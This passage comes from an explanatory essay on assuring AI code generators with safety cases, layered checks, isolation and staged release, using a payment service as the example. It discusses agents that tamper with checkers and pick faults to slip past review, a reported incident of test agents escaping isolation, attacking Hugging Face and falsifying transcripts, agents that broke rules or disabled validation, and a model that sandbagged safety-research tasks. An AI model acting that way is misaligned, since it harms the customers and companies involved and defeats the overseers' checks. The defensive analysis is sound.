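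The rules address interference between tools. Under DO-330's supporting material, when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the team should consider whether a single error could affect both and whether the unqualified tool could disrupt the checker. Using separate development teams or different technical methods can reduce the risk of a shared error. But this guidance dates from 2011, when no unqualified tool would tamper with a printed verdict, as one of the agents in Philipp's tests did. Separate standards, such as DO-326A for aircraft and ISO/SAE 21434 for cars, cover deliberate attacks, but they were written with human attackers in mind.

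Testing cannot show that level A software meets its acceptable failure rate, which is around one failure in a billion flight hours. Much of the confidence in such software comes from separate people carefully examining its requirements, code and tests, and that confidence is lost if one model writes all three.

The rules therefore work for generated code as long as the verification is as complete and independent as they assume. That will become harder to maintain as generators produce more code, because the expense of human verification will stand out more as writing code takes less time. A manufacturer may then want AI to do the checking too. A checker at TQL-5 needs to meet only 14 objectives, but the manufacturer would still have to show that it does its stated job, which would be hard for the AI reviewers that Pereira and colleagues tested. For the elevator function, the manufacturer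 would do better to have people write the requirements, base the tests on those requirements alone, and run the tests on a machine that the generator cannot access.

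## How do partial guarantees add up to a decision to use the system?

Regulators accept a list of objectives for an airliner's flight-control software, but a company that wants a code generator to maintain its payment service has no such list. The company may have test scores, reviewers, a few proofs and the developer's own account of the model. Each covers only part of the risk, so someone has to decide whether together they are enough. Engineers in several industries make this decision using a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

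### A safety case for a payment service

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which this holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. A list of good practices is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why following them makes the risk acceptable.

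For the payment service, the scope might be one fixed version of the generator, with fixed instructions and tools, proposing changes for the next three months. The objective might be to keep the chance that its changes cost customers more than £100,000 in that time at or below 1%. The argument could rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment matches an order that the customer approved, and no order is paid twice | A machine-checked proof about the module that moves money, repeated after every change | Other code can move money without using the module |
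| Few other serious faults reach customers | Hidden tests, human review, and counts of faults found later | Tests and reviewers miss the same faults |
| The agent cannot touch live money or data while it works | It has no live passwords and no route to the live system | A shared service gives it an indirect route |
| Staff can notice and undo a bad change in time | Release to a few customers first, and regular practice in restoring the old version | The fault stays hidden until a certain date |

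A large loss would probably require money to go to the wrong place. The proof and the limits on the agent are meant to prevent that. Tests, review and cautious release deal with smaller faults, such as a payment page that stops loading.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls such doubts *defeaters* and sorts them by what they call into question. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence against the claim, such as a customer being charged twice after a generated change. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the generator had seen the hidden tests. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, the tests may be good but cover only card payments when the service also handles bank transfers.

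Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document only serves to approve a decision already made. They argue that AI developers write their safety cases too late and in effect claim that a model is safe because nobody found a problem with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

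A company that buys a code generator can design everything around the model, though not the model itself. For example, it can decide which code may move money and what the agent may access. It should start the safety case before it connects the generator, while those decisions are still open.

### Adding up the checks

Suppose the generator submits 1,000 changes a week and 5% of them carry a serious fault. Tests catch 80% of these 50 faults, which leaves ten. If reviewers catch 60% of the rest, four reach production:

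$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.8) \times (1 - 0.6) = 4.$$

The 60% in this formula has to be the share that reviewers catch *among the faults that the tests missed*. A company is more likely to know the share they catch overall, which can be much higher. Reviewers who saw all 50 faults might catch 30 of them, or 60%. If the tests would have caught 28 of those 30 anyway, review adds only two of the ten faults that the tests missed, or 20%, and eight remain. An overall rate of 60% is compatible with anywhere from zero to ten remaining faults, but eight is the safer assumption because different checks often fail on the same hard cases.

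To measure how often reviewers catch faults that its tests miss, the company can collect old faults that got past the tests, put them into ordinary-looking changes and count how many the reviewers notice. This takes a fair number of faults, because if reviewers catch six out of ten, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Four faults a week is about 200 a year, and eight is about 400. A payment company is unlikely to accept either figure if any of those faults could empty an account. It can look for a better generator or add another kind of check, but it also needs to limit what a fault that the checks miss can do.

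### When the generator selects its faults

The sum works for accidents because it uses an average. Let $m(f)$ be the chance that a fault $f$ gets past every check, and let $p(f)$ be the share of accidental faults that are of that kind. The share of accidental faults that survive is

$$\sum_f p(f)\, m(f),$$

which is 8% in the example where four of the 50 remain. A generator that wants its sabotage to succeed, and knows the checks well, would select the fault with the highest $m(f)$. If it can think of 100 ways to steal money, each with an independent 8% chance of getting past the checks, the chance that at least one would work is

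$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

It only has to submit that one. A real generator could not predict exactly which fault would survive, but it may have read the company's tests, and it gets information about them from every rejected change. The company would see no warning in its statistics, because the other 999 changes that week would contain ordinary mistakes, which the checks would catch at the usual rate.

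A sound proof does not depend on an average, because $m(f)$ is zero for every fault that violates the proved property. However long the generator searches, it will not find a change that pays an order twice and passes the proof check. It could still look for a harmful change that the property does not cover, such as one that sends customers' names to a stranger, or attack the software around the checker, where most of the attacks planted in Philipp's system succeeded. The company therefore has to protect the checker, and should use proofs for the properties whose violation would harm it most.

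### What an agent does while it writes

Checks on finished code do not cover the harm that an agent can do before it submits a single line.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

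Most agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They soon worked out the answers another way, but believed the automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers reached by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

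Some agents also tried to falsify the records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But one of the more severe cases was a malicious pull request with a misleading description, which a company's code reviewers would have to catch.

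The setting was unusual because the test asked for hacking and OpenAI had left out many of its normal safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this itself. The outside investigators did not assess its safeguards, and OpenAI could redact their report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

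Agents can do damage on ordinary programming jobs too. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes one agent that was told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files, and the system failed to start. Another responded to an error by disabling the code that validated the data.

### Ordinary limits

Written rules are weak protection. *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) gives a first-hand account of a coding agent that ignored a rule in capital letters and twice pushed its changes to the shared repository. The company should enforce its limits on an agent in software that the agent cannot alter.

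For the payment service, the agent can work in an isolated copy of the project with invented customer data. It needs permission to propose changes but not to approve them, and its passwords should expire when the task ends. It should have no direct access to production. A separate system can build, test and release the code, accepting only the proposed change from the agent. These limits also mean that the agent can't investigate a fault that has appeared only with live data until an engineer reproduces it with invented data.

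Isolation tends to fail where exceptions are made. OpenAI's agents had access to an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed to install, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that no single control is fully robust. It recommends using several independent controls for each purpose and continually trying to break them, because later changes to a system can reopen old gaps.

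Somebody also has to be ready to stop the agent. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company can ask its agent to report a task that seems impossible, and should not count that report as a failure.

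### Releasing changes in stages

The company may be able to tolerate eight remaining faults a week in the help pages but not in the code that moves money. It can therefore sort changes by the worst outcome they could cause.

| What the change affects | Worst outcome | Requirements before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of help pages | Confused customers | Automatic tests |
| Layout of receipts | Wrong amounts on display | Hidden tests and a small first release |
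| Fraud screening | Thousands of blocked payments, or a wave of fraud | An engineer's review and a slow release |
| Code that moves money | Stolen money | A proof, an engineer's review and a slow release |
| Tests, proof checker or the agent's permissions | Failure of the other safeguards | Only people may make the change |

The sorting has to be based on what the code can access, however the generator describes it. For example, a new help page that can run a script might record the card numbers that customers type.

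A small first release limits the harm from faults that get through. Suppose the service handles a million payments a day, and a change charges one customer in 10,000 twice. If everyone gets the change at once, there will be about 100 double charges on the first day. If 1% of customers get it, there will be one on average. The chance of at least one double charge is then 63% after a day and 95% after three. A small release helps only if somebody recognises the double charge, and it is useless against a backdoor triggered by a secret string.

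Staff should also be able to restore the previous version within minutes. That does not recover money the service has already sent, so the service could hold large or unusual transfers for a few hours and keep records that let staff correct the rest. A change that deletes or converts stored data needs a backup that someone has tested by restoring it.

Aviation takes a similar approach to new aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights, while testing before approval might provide only about 1,000, far too few to predict a lifetime without failures. But at first, regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly during, say, the next six months. If those fly without failures, their record supports flying a larger fleet for the following six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data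 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same idea for self-driving cars, with cautious statistical limits on how far each stage may go.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has handled $t$ payments without a fault a $t/(t+s)$ chance of handling the next $s$ without one. After 10,000 payments without a fault, that chance is about 91% for the next 1,000 but only 9% for the next 100,000. Dividing the 100,000 into stages doesn't change the 9%, but it means the first failure will probably come while few customers are exposed, and the company can stop before many more are.

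### Starting again with each new model

When the company switches to a new model, much of this record loses its value. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a certain amount of improvement in the model, after which the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record adds to confidence when a self-driving vehicle moves to a new, slightly less hazardous setting. In its example, 200 clean runs in the new setting give a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%. An even longer old record would hardly help, because the assessors' initial assumptions limit how much it can add. A new code generator is a harder case because the system itself has changed as well as its setting.

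The company could have the new model attempt the old one's tasks for a few weeks without using the new model's changes, then compare the two models' faults. After that, the new model can start with help pages and receipts while the old one keeps working on fraud screening.

Anthropic is experimenting with a waiting period for its own models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

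techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic's plans and delays are hard for outsiders to check. Safety and security work is exempt from the 14 days, and the company itself decides what counts. The objection is reasonable, though evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the rule if they had enough access and could publish what they found.

The value of a wait also depends on what happens during it. If a new model made 1,000 changes a week on exempt work and none had a serious fault, two weeks would support a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on its rate of serious faults for that work. The model could still behave differently on capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI described them as safety research.

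### Should a good record earn more freedom?

A company would normally trust an engineer more after 10,000 good changes, and there are sound reasons to treat an AI system the same way. Reviewers are short of time, and a long record of good changes is evidence that accidental faults are rare. If that record never reduced the amount of checking, the company would keep paying for checks it might not need.

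A clean record in production depends on both the generator and the checks on its code. If reviewers sent back 200 faulty changes, the record is clean because they caught those faults. To justify less review, the company has to examine what the reviewers caught for each kind of task separately.

More freedom also puts the generator in a new setting. If OpenAI's hundredfold difference is right, the surrounding instructions and software can greatly change how the same model behaves. An agent's record without access to live money is weak evidence of what it would do with access. Its good behaviour may also have depended on its limited ability, which was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

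The hardest objection concerns a generator with a hidden aim, which would have every reason to build up a good record first. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance of such an aim. An honest generator has a 90% chance of a clean year, because it makes occasional mistakes, while a scheming one is so careful that its chance is nearly 100%. After a clean year, the chance of a hidden aim is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

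The clean year has slightly *raised* the suspicion. These numbers are only illustrative, but a record that both kinds of generator would produce will not reduce the suspicion much.

How much freedom the agent should get for a good record therefore depends on the kind of failure the company is worried about. On help pages, the main concern is accidents that do little harm, so a good record can justify dropping routine review. For the code that moves money, the company should relax a limit only on evidence that would hold even if the agent were hostile, such as a proof or a restriction that the agent cannot remove.

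People can reasonably disagree about fraud screening, because a full specification is hard to write and reviewing every change is expensive. One compromise is to review a random fifth of the changes and hide the selection from the generator. Even perfect reviewers would then miss a single sabotaged change 80% of the time, but if there were ten, they would miss all of them only 11% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage one bad change could do before staff noticed and reversed it.
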